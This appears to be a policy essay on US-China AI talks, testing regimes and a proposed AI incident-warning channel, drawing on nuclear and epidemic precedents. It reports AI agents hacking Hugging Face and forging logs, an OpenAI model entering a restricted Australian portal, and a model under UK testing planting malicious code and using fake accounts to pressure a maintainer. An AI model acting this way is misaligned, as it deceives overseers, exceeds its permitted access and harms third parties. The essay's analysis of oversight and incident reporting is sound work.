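Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, and the White House published the results late the following night. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. China's commerce ministry had described the New York session a day earlier, in a statement carried by Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The two governments described the dialogue differently:

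| | White House | Chinese commerce ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which it said both sides would use | Artificial intelligence |
| Setting | A dialogue in its own right | Part of the trade consultations |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | None given |
| Next step | Another exchange by November 2026 | "Close communication", with no date |
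| Testing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Some differences between the two accounts are unsurprising, because the ministry was reporting on the preparatory session and the White House on the summit. China's list of summit results, which Xinhua published, also included the dialogue and the channel for AI incidents. Neither government appears to have denied what the other announced.

The United States seems to have wanted the shared term more than China did. In November, the Chinese account of the leaders' next meeting still had Xi talking about artificial intelligence, and only Trump about super intelligence. The difference matters because the first step towards comparable tests is a shared vocabulary. Two governments that use different names for the whole subject still have a lot of work to do to agree on what counts as an "attempt" or a "success".

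Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, immediately set a limit on the talks, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Exchanging testing methods would respect that limit, but a rule requiring every country to test its models might not.

### Did the November session take place?

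On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the next round to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the prepared text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the most specific public commitment on testing that either government has made to the other, though it states only what one minister expected.

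In Chinese, ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reported that Bessent hoped to exchange *guifan*, which can mean standards or norms, on testing large models. The term is slightly stronger than "best practices" because people are supposed to follow *guifan*, whereas anyone may ignore a best practice. A journalist chose the word, and it is not an official translation, but negotiators would have to settle such differences in wording before they signed anything.

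Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for more coordination against the security risks of AI and said the technology must always remain under human control. Trump asked for cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The Xinhua account does not include that agreement.

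It is unclear whether a separate session of the dialogue took place. Neither account mentions one, says who would have led it, or refers to testing. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel. The Korea Times had taken the White House's "next exchange" to mean the leaders' own meeting. If that is right, the governments met their deadline with a conversation between the two presidents, who could not have compared evaluation protocols.

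### Why a finance ministry leads

The US Treasury runs the American side of the AI dialogue because the dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations, which Trump had assigned to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent also has a professional interest in the subject and has warned that criminals could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale.

The arrangement has some advantages. Bessent is close to Trump, and He Lifeng sits on China's Politburo, so each can get an answer from his president. Their teams also meet often, and the September session took place during their eighth round of trade talks. The delegations that met in Geneva had no other business together, and they never met again.

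The disadvantages would appear once the talks became technical. Asia Society points out that Bessent has a small staff and the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI. He Lifeng oversees finance and trade, but not the internet regulator or the security ministries that would have to approve a joint test. China could sign a commitment that its negotiator lacks the authority to carry out, as happened with patent rights under the science agreement.

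Trade negotiators are also used to exchanging concessions, but MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the AI dialogue should not work that way. They want each side to describe how it assesses and reduces a few specific risks, and to adopt whatever seems useful without waiting for the other. They would keep export controls off the agenda, which is harder when the same two people are bargaining over tariffs and export controls in the same week. If the tariff truce collapses, the AI talks could easily collapse too.

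Washington has also mixed the subjects. According to Chen, it wanted to use the September session to raise Chinese distillation, which is training a model on the output of a stronger American one. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad.

### Who could compare the tests

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, meaning that the people who know how to test models are not the ones who can make decisions.

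Most of the American expertise is at CAISI, the AI testing centre within the standards agency NIST. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI cannot stop a release. Its political position was also weak in the first half of 2026. In April the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. CAISI has also published assessments of Chinese models, which might make it an awkward partner for China.

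The Department of Energy is another possibility. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons. Some of these laboratories took part in the exchanges with Russian and Chinese weapons scientists in the 1990s, so they have experience deciding what to tell a rival.

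China has more candidates and no obvious leader among them. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders unveiled in February 2025, is often described as China's AI safety institute, but it is a network of existing organisations and tests nothing itself. Several of its members do test models:

- *The Shanghai AI Laboratory* published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI in July 2025, together with the consultancy Concordia AI.
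- *CAICT*, the state research academy, contributed to the Singapore Consensus, as CAISI did not.
- *The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* has relevant skills, but the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2025.

Zeng Yi, a scientist who helped convene the network, runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Asia Society suggests watching whether China includes Zeng in its delegation, as a sign of how seriously China takes the technical side.

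Kratsios's office and Yin's ministry could bring these people together, since they already chair the joint commission under the bilateral science agreement. Kratsios called his early September meeting with Yin "great". But the science agreement excludes AI, and in June Kratsios accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of stealing from an Anthropic model. It would be simpler for Bessent and He to set up a technical group under their own dialogue, run by one testing body from each country. The Group of Scientific Experts worked that way on seismology.

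American testers would have almost no existing relationship with Chinese researchers to build on. Asia Society reports that US officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended.

### What each country tests for

A June 2026 executive order created the American system for the strongest models, which is mostly about hacking. Security agencies, working with CAISI, are to build a classified benchmark to determine which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. By early September the government had not published its criteria.

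Chinese testing is broader, and parts of it are compulsory. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, requires developers of large language models to pass a security assessment before it approves a service for public use. The agency's head is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department, so controlling what chatbots say is a central part of the job.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The revision grades risks and covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for hacking or for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official list of the risks from advanced AI. It is a natural starting point for talks, since American experts can ask how Chinese testers would measure each item.

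In July 2026, a research centre under China's industry ministry began building a safety benchmark, saying that existing frameworks did not meet its needs. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks and use both automated stress tests and human reviewers. None of the six dimensions refers to hacking or weapons, although some of the 31 risks may. The newest Chinese and American benchmarks could therefore have very little in common.

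| Risk | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Main subject of the June 2026 order | In the 2025 framework |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Classified nuclear tests since 2024 | In the 2025 framework |
| Loss of control | Outside the main focus of the order | In the 2025 framework |
| Political and other banned content | Outside the order | Central to the regulator's work, and probably part of "content safety" |

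The two countries' aims overlap in the first three rows. Neither government wants a criminal group to shut down a hospital network or a lone extremist to make a pathogen, and neither loses anything if the other gets better at preventing this. A Tsinghua University publication makes the same argument about biological misuse. Asia Society thinks weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest subject to start with. Hacking is more urgent, but each country accuses the other of it. The NSA, which has a leading role in the American tests, also has an offensive mission. A government that explained its hacking tests in detail could reveal which attacks it considers valuable.

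China's position on loss of control appears to have changed a great deal. Chinese delegates dismissed the subject in Geneva in 2024. In July 2026, almost 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide it. Within weeks of OpenAI's account of the attack, China's internet regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks". Bessent also put runaway agents among the main risks for the talks, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). But testing methods are weakest for this risk. Even the friendly governments of the Network have not yet written guidance on testing what a model does without being asked.

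The two countries disagree most clearly about political content. Chinese researchers and officials have more often stressed threats to social stability, including chatbots that give answers the censors forbid, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). That standard would count a model as unsafe for accurately discussing a banned subject, which most Americans would consider honest.

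Including political content in a safety score could make comparisons misleading even if nobody argued about it. Suppose a benchmark averages six scores with equal weight. One model scores 95 on everything except robustness, where it gets 35 because simple tricks defeat its safeguards. Another scores 95 on everything except content safety, where it gets 35 because it answers political questions freely. Both average 85. An American official would worry about the first model and a Chinese censor about the second, but neither could identify the problem from the average. The solution is to report each test separately, as the Network's members have already agreed to do, and to leave political content out of the joint tests.

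Chinese and American developers also release their models differently. Chinese developers publish nearly all of theirs for anyone to download and modify, while American companies keep their strongest ones in their own data centres. Anybody can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so testing it with the safeguards on shows little about how it could be misused. Open release also lets American institutes test Chinese models without asking, while Chinese institutes need permission to test the best American ones. Chinese researchers argue that a serious safety assessment requires access to the model, but American officials tend to interpret this as a request for technology. Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos.

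### Two camps

The two governments are talking to each other, but both are also asking other countries to take sides. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, and Xi promoted the plan to Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2025. The organization had 29 founding states in July 2026 and 38 by August. The July figure is consistent with an Asia Times report that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, at its Shanghai conference that month.

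The United States has planned to tell 35 countries by letter that they cannot belong to both camps. Participants at a 2026 G7 meeting raised the idea of an American-led coalition to shape AI rules, though the US administration has also urged the G20 not to make such rules. In September, China signed a G20 statement discouraging AI-specific regulation, which suggests its position is more flexible than the rivalry between the organisations implies.

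Forcing states to choose between the Shanghai organisation and Western testing groups would damage shared testing norms more than it would damage the bilateral talks. Bessent and He can meet regardless of which groups other countries join. But smaller states could be useful go-betweens by hosting a joint exercise, supplying testers who speak other languages, or checking a disputed score, and fewer could do this if joining the Shanghai organisation made them unwelcome in Western groups. Each camp would then probably develop its own methods and criticise only the other camp's lapses, so testing norms would be shared only within each camp.

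So far the Chinese organisation is a weak rival to the Network on testing. Its membership shows that many governments want help with AI and a say in how AI is governed, but it doesn't show that they agree on how to measure a model. A state could reasonably want Chinese help with data centres and Western help with testing, and the United States would be wise to let it have both.

### Are the talks worth anything?

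Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to. MacCarthy and Schonander expect repeated technical exchanges to restore a minimum of trust, after which the two sides might discuss red lines or limits on releases. Sullivan similarly called the Lima statement on nuclear weapons "a breaking of the seal". In this view, the first agreements matter mainly because they make later ones possible.

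Sceptics can point to how little the talks have produced. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, observed before the Washington summit that Trump and Xi had signed nothing on AI after their talks in May. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that Trump was rejecting guardrails in public while officials were discussing them. The Lima statement did not require either country to change what it was doing.

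The sceptics' theoretical point is that talking is a cheap signal, which a government can send just as easily whether or not it is sincere. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that China seriously intends to test its models for dangerous abilities. A sincere government would almost certainly attend talks, with a probability of, say, 95%, but an insincere one might attend with a probability of 90%, since attending looks good. After China attends, the official should put the chance that it is sincere at

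$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.5} \approx 0.51.$$

Now suppose China delays a leading company's model because it failed a test. If a sincere government would do that 40% of the time and an insincere one 5% of the time, the same calculation gives an 89% chance that the government is sincere. The numbers are invented, but they show why one delayed release would be more reassuring than many meetings. Chinese officials have similar reasons to doubt American promises while American testing remains voluntary. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Laurie Chen that the Chinese side doubts whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

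This is a good argument against treating attendance as evidence of restraint. It is weaker against the exchange that Bessent described, because testers can learn from a method whatever the motives of the people who explain it. If a Chinese tester describes a better way to stop a model from finding test answers online, an American tester can try it.

Another objection is that the talks are a way to gather intelligence, and some of their supporters openly say so. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, values the dialogue because it helps Washington see where China is going with AI and where it is succeeding or failing. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), she asks whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials can read these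 public remarks too. Chinese commentators also question Washington's motives, saying it wanted talks because it feared it was losing the race.

The talks can be useful even when governments use them to gather intelligence, since a government can only be reassured by learning something true about its rival. But the best testers know the most about their country's models, so a cautious government will keep them at home and send diplomats with prepared statements. This seems to be roughly what has happened so far. A joint test on a public model would reduce the risk that testers reveal secrets about their own country's models.

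MacCarthy and Schonander say the parties to a US-China dialogue should aim for a common understanding of a few risks and of technical ways to reduce them, not for a binding treaty "or even shared norms". Such a dialogue could still take the first three of the five steps towards a norm: a common vocabulary, a protocol that both countries run, and comparable results, though it could not make either country answerable to the other for skipping a test.

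Asia Society expects that setting up even a limited system of technical channels and political oversight will take at least one to two years. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could each name the institution that will do the work on testing if they want more than another exchange of views.

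## Could rival states warn each other of AI incidents?

The most practical AI agreement between the United States and China is a line for incident warnings, since it does not require them to share any tests. States have sent each other similar warnings about nuclear accidents, epidemics and missile launches for decades. Those systems have mostly worked well for routine events but badly for embarrassing ones.

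### What the two governments have agreed

Bessent's proposal of 20 September 2026 covered only AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented it as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, both governments announced the channel in almost identical words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), but neither defined "incident".

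In his speech on 10 November, Bessent spoke of prompt notices about serious incidents involving either country's models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that he gave no start date and did not explain how the two sides would handle an alert. A week later, EconoTimes reported that the threshold for a warning and the steps that would follow one were still unpublished. Neither government appears to have released anything about the channel since, even after the Shenzhen summit.

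The two American descriptions differ in scope. If a criminal in Shanghai used an American model to empty accounts at a Chinese bank, the November wording would cover it as a serious incident involving an American model. The September wording required a threat to American national security, which this theft would hardly pose.

Military incidents may fall under a separate arrangement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* (2026) describes a case that could fall under either the memorandum or the AI safety channel. It relays a CNN report that the United States nearly moved to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East that spring because of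 a false AI output. The Pentagon seems unlikely to volunteer that information to Beijing through any channel.

### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Sweden asked Moscow for an explanation, and Soviet television announced the accident that evening.

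By the end of September, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The state where the accident happens must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That state reports the time, place and nature of the accident, then the likely cause, the size of the release, the weather and the measures it has taken. Each member names a contact point that can be reached at any hour.

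The convention covers private companies under a state's jurisdiction as well as the state's own plants. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily.

This arrangement is weak because the state that has the accident decides whether the release matters to other states. In autumn 2017, as after Chernobyl thirty years earlier, European countries learned of a radioactive release from their own monitoring stations, which picked up ruthenium at levels too low to harm the public. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no state has ever reported an accident that would explain the release.

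The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale is a separate tool for telling the public how severe an event is. It runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Raters consider harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed. Under the last criterion, an event that hurt nobody can reach level 3 if almost no protection was left to prevent an accident.

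The scale is much less useful in the first hours. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at 4, then raised the rating to 5 after a week and 7 after a month. A government that waits for a reliable rating will warn others far too late, so the duty to warn should depend on simpler facts.

### Epidemics and the four questions

The International Health Regulations of 2005 come closer to what an AI channel needs, because health officials often have to report an event before they know what it is. A national authority has 48 hours to assess an urgent report. It asks four questions:

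1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. It must report a few diseases, such as smallpox, whatever the answers. The WHO may also ask a government to confirm news from other sources, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

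In the winter of 2019–20, the WHO's power to request information mattered more than China's duty to report it. The WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December from a local health authority's website. It asked China about them the next day and got information on 3 January. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then or soon after, but the genome was not public until a team in Shanghai released it on 11 January. China confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. Part of the delay arose within China, where local officials reportedly bypassed the automatic reporting system built after the 2003 SARS epidemic.

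The regulations also do little for governments that report promptly. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the United States and others were announcing travel bans on southern Africa. South Africa complained that these countries were punishing it for good science. A state that answers yes to the fourth question is in effect predicting that its report will reduce its trade.

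Indonesia's dispute with the WHO was about who profits from shared virus samples. In early 2007 it stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratory network after learning that an Australian company had made a trial vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia had more deaths from the virus than any other country and feared that only richer countries could afford the vaccine. Governments did not agree on a framework until 2011. Under it, manufacturers that use the network help pay for it and promise some vaccine or other help in a pandemic.

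An AI equivalent of the virus sample would be the malicious code an agent wrote, or a log of how it broke in. The recipient needs these to defend itself, but could also use them to copy the attack. States could follow the 2011 solution and agree in advance on what a recipient may do with the material and what it owes in return. But compliance would be much harder to check, because a vaccine is sold openly, while a government that uses a borrowed hacking technique will try to keep it secret.

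### Hotlines and notification centres

During the Cuban missile crisis, a long message from Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Kennedy in readable form. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a direct teletype line in August 1963. Its best-known use came on 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, when President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. An AI channel would carry a very similar message, that something alarming is happening but isn't aimed at the other country.

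In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union went further, promising to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. An AI agreement could usefully borrow the word "unexplained", so that a government could report an incident before its investigators know the cause.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to create the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, where duty officers in Washington and Moscow exchange short, routine messages in fixed formats about missile launches and other activities covered by arms control agreements. When Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, it stopped sending the notices the treaty required but said it would keep announcing launches of long-range missiles. Both sides would lose if a test launch were mistaken for an attack, and this shared interest has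 outlasted most of their other cooperation. The Obama administration also used the centers in October 2016 to warn Russia about cyber interference in the American election.

American experience with China is worse. The two countries have a presidential hotline, agreed in 1998, and a Defense Telephone Link, agreed in 2008. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the US ambassador could not get anyone in Beijing to take his call for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused the American defence secretary's request to speak to his counterpart.

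New equipment would not have fixed either case, because Chinese officials rarely speak to foreigners in a crisis before their leaders have settled a position. Many of them also suspect that reliable crisis lines make American patrols near China safer and therefore more frequent. A written notice needs only a duty officer to read it, rather than a senior person to answer a call, and the Chinese leadership can take its time over a reply. The notification centre is therefore a better model for AI incidents than the hotline.

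*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, lists four gaps that a dedicated channel would fill: speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Expertise may be the largest gap, because an officer who knows ships and aircraft may not understand a message about a stolen AI model and may report it as an attack.

### What should count as an AI incident

Several bodies have defined AI incidents, or made rules for reporting them, for their own purposes:

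| Source | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OECD (2024) | An AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | None |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | For high-risk systems, 15 days at most; 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
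| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Injury or death after theft of a model or loss of control over it; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way outside a test of that behaviour | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules (2025) | Network incidents in four grades, whether or not AI is involved | One hour for operators of critical infrastructure; four for most others |

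The three Western definitions mainly concern harm that has already happened. The OECD has a second category, the "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. A warning channel would mostly carry reports of hazards, since a warning is most useful before harm occurs.

The deadlines also suit different purposes. European and Californian regulators want an accurate account of what a company did wrong, and 15 days is reasonable for that. The Chinese rules are for emergencies. An American official who had worked only with a 15-day rule might think a warning sent after two days was fast, while a Chinese counterpart might see the delay as concealment.

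None of these rules tells a government to warn another government, so the two countries would have to write that part themselves. They could adapt the four health questions:

1. Has the event caused serious harm, or could it soon?
2. Did an AI system do something that its operators had not authorised or cannot explain?
3. Has it reached systems in another country, or could it?
4. Could another government mistake it for a deliberate attack?

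Requiring any two yeses would set the bar too low. A hospital model that kills a patient through an unexplained error gets a yes to the first two questions, but no foreign government needs to hear about it that day. A better rule would require a yes to the second question and to either the third or the fourth. This would cover a runaway agent but leave out ordinary crime in which the AI did what the criminal asked. Thefts of powerful models would need a separate line in the rules, as smallpox has, because a thief may copy a model without the model doing anything unusual.

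The rule would miss some misuse that both governments care about, such as a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot. But if they reported all AI-assisted crime, the duty officers would receive more reports than they could handle. A monthly summary would be enough for most of those cases.

### Who finds out, and how fast

Countries can detect radioactive fallout and disease that spread from abroad. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network may leave traces too, but the victim sees only the intrusion. The evidence that it was an accident is in the developer's logs, in another country, and the developer's own government may not have seen it.

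The nuclear risk reduction centres report what governments do with their own weapons, whereas private companies hold the most advanced AI, and some recent break-ins came to light only because companies reported them. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks with a Bilateral Communication Channel?*, Al-Sayed (2026) considers this the main weakness of the nuclear model and concludes that a channel is pointless without regulation of the companies. That seems too strong, since a government could still pass on whatever it learned, but she is right that it cannot promise to report incidents that companies don't have to disclose. Most power reactors in Japan and the United States are private too, and the nuclear convention works there because national law obliges their operators to report.

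An incident in Australia shows how slow voluntary reporting can be, even between parties on good terms. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted part of a government portal for health statistics. The company told the responsible agency 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It sent the warning to a public inbox, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach 'obviously unacceptable'* (2026). Emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show further delays inside the Australian government. The public heard about the break-in on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to report it.

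The facts were still in dispute at that point. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its model had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, while Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server. Neither side found evidence that the model had reached patients' records. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee.

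If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its security staff might have found an intruder from an American company's network in June and had no explanation until September. They would probably have concluded that American intelligence was behind it.

A workable system needs two deadlines. The company might have 24 hours from discovery to tell its own government, and the government another 24 to send a first notice abroad. The total of 48 hours is shorter than the 72 in the health regulations, because AI agents act faster than most viruses spread. The first notice could be wrong about the cause as long as an update followed within a few days. Neither deadline would help with an incident that the company took months to notice, so a government that finds a strange intruder should also be able to ask about it and get a first answer within a day. China and the United States each expect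 to be the victim of such incidents, so both would have reason to want that right.

### Why a government would report at all

A government will report an incident if it expects to suffer less by reporting than by hiding it. Let *b* be the cost of reporting, in blame and in what the rival learns. Let *q* be the chance that the truth comes out anyway, *h* the cost if it does, and *g* what the government gains from warning, such as help or a calmer rival. It should report when

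$$b < q\,h + g.$$

With invented values of *b* = 10, *h* = 30 and *g* = 2, reporting is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above (10 − 2)/30, or about 27%. Exposure of the Chernobyl accident was nearly certain once the wind had carried fallout to Sweden, and the Soviet government still hid the accident for two days. If a model escapes its controls inside a company's own data centre, the chance of exposure might be a few per cent.

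If the two sides agreed to keep notices confidential and not to answer them with sanctions or public accusations, *b* might fall to 5. Reporting would then be the better choice whenever the chance of exposure was above 10%. Protecting employees who speak up would also favor reporting, by raising *q*. But neither government can fully promise restraint. For example, an American president who heard that a Chinese AI agent had entered a power company's network would face demands from Congress to respond.

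Protection from blame also makes it easier to lie. A state that had hacked its rival on purpose could send a notice blaming a rogue agent, so the recipient should check each notice. The explanation is more believable if the intrusion stops within hours and the sender identifies the accounts and machines involved so that the victim can clean up, because a spy agency would be reluctant to give up its access that way. A recipient can reasonably disbelieve a state that reports three rogue agents in a year, all in defence ministries.

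### One test, written up as a notice

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It published its analysis in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

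This case would hardly count under the existing definitions. Without harm, the OECD would class it as a hazard rather than an incident, and the EU would not class it as a serious incident. California's law covers models that deceive their developer, but this model deceived a stranger. The case would probably not have met Bessent's proposed national security test either.

Under the adapted questions it would. The answer to the first is doubtful, but the answers to the other three are yes. The second is yes because the model did something its testers did not intend. The third is yes because malicious code in a public software project can reach all its users, who live in many countries. The fourth is yes because the attack came from a test run by a government body with "security" in its name.

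It is less clear who should have sent the notice. Britain ran the test, an American company built the model, and the US-China channel does not include Britain. The most sensible rule is that the state where the system was running reports the incident, as with nuclear accidents, and the developer's state helps with technical questions. Britain would then need its own channel to China or would have to ask the US to pass the message on, which the US might not want to do when the bad news is about an American model.

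A first notice could look like this:

| Field | What Britain could tell | What it should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Event | During a safety test, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press for its acceptance | The agent's instructions and tools |
| Time | Start and end, with time zone | Nothing |
| Intent | An accident; no official ordered an attack on the project | The other tests in the series and their scores |
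| Status | Whether the institute has stopped the agent, and whether anyone accepted the code | How the institute monitors its agents |
| Advice | The project, the accounts and the versions to check | Any flaw that the maintainer has not yet fixed |
| Severity | Provisional level, with the reason | Nothing |
| Contact | A named tester whom the recipient can call at any hour | Nothing |

A Chinese duty officer could act on this warning within minutes by finding out whether any important Chinese system used the software. The officer could also check part of the warning, since submissions to public projects are usually open to everyone, but would at first have to take the statement about intent on trust.

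The information an official would have held back in July proved less sensitive than they might have feared. In October the institute publicly reported that it had replayed the scenario, and that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Anthropic also published an assessment, which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But a failed attack on public software is a fairly easy case. If the agent had got into a bank through an unknown flaw, "the versions to check" would have been exactly what an attacker wanted to know. The sender of the notice would then have had to wait until the flaw was fixed, or describe the defence without revealing the flaw.

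### What scientists can add

Diplomats have mostly set up hotlines between governments without scientists, but they can't ensure on their own that both sides will interpret a message about a misbehaving AI model the same way.

A severity scale would be the obvious place for AI testers to start. They could adapt the nuclear scale's three criteria to cover harm, loss of control over the model, and how many safeguards were left. The British incident would score zero for harm but fairly high on the other two, because a model with its safeguards off was acting on the open internet. American and Chinese testers could each rate the same 20 published incidents and compare the results to find out whether they understood the scale in the same way. If one side gave the Australian break-in a 1 and the other gave it a 4, they would want to learn that from an exercise and not from a real alert. Neither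 the scale nor the exercise would require access to anyone's model.

Named technical contacts would help answer the questions that the first notice always raises. OpenAI's message to a public inbox shows what happens without such contacts. They should work for bodies that keep staff on duty at night, which neither the Treasury nor a testing centre normally does. The emergency teams that handle ordinary hacking would be better placed to receive notices, with AI testers on call to interpret them.

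Regular drills are an inexpensive way to find faults in these warning arrangements. Operators have tested the Washington-Moscow line every hour since the 1960s. The IAEA runs exercises for the nuclear convention that range from checking whether contact points answer to rehearsing a severe accident over a day or more. China's national computer emergency team also takes part in an annual drill with its counterparts across Asia and the Pacific, including those of Australia, Japan and Taiwan. Chinese incident responders therefore already practise with teams whose governments are on poor terms with theirs.

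The United States and China have tried something similar before. In September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed on a dialogue about cybercrime with its own hotline, and officials held a tabletop exercise the following spring. The talks lapsed after a meeting in October 2017. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* draws a more hopeful lesson from the two countries' maritime safety talks, arguing that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides get something practical from them. But China stayed away from the maritime talks in 2020 and suspended them from 2022 to 2024 over Taiwan.

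Given that record, the scientists probably can't keep a channel open when a president or a general secretary wants it closed. They could aim more modestly to make its routine exchanges useful enough that each side would miss them, as Russia apparently would miss the missile launch notices. A good first drill would replay the Australian case with invented names. The American side would send the notice on the first day instead of the eighty-fourth, and the Chinese side would have to say what it understood the notice to mean.

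## Which test methods and results can a state share without helping its rival?

Comparing tests can reveal a lot more than a drill with invented names, which gives away almost nothing about anyone's models. For example, a tester who explains how to measure whether a model can attack a power grid has to explain something about attacking power grids. If the United States and China want comparable tests, they have to decide which parts of testing are safe to share and find ways to compare results without sharing the rest.

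### How a test can help a rival

A good test of whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus breaks the job into steps, focuses on the steps where amateurs usually fail, and includes correct answers so that testers can mark it. Anyone who obtains the test and its answers therefore has a fairly good guide to the hardest parts of the job.

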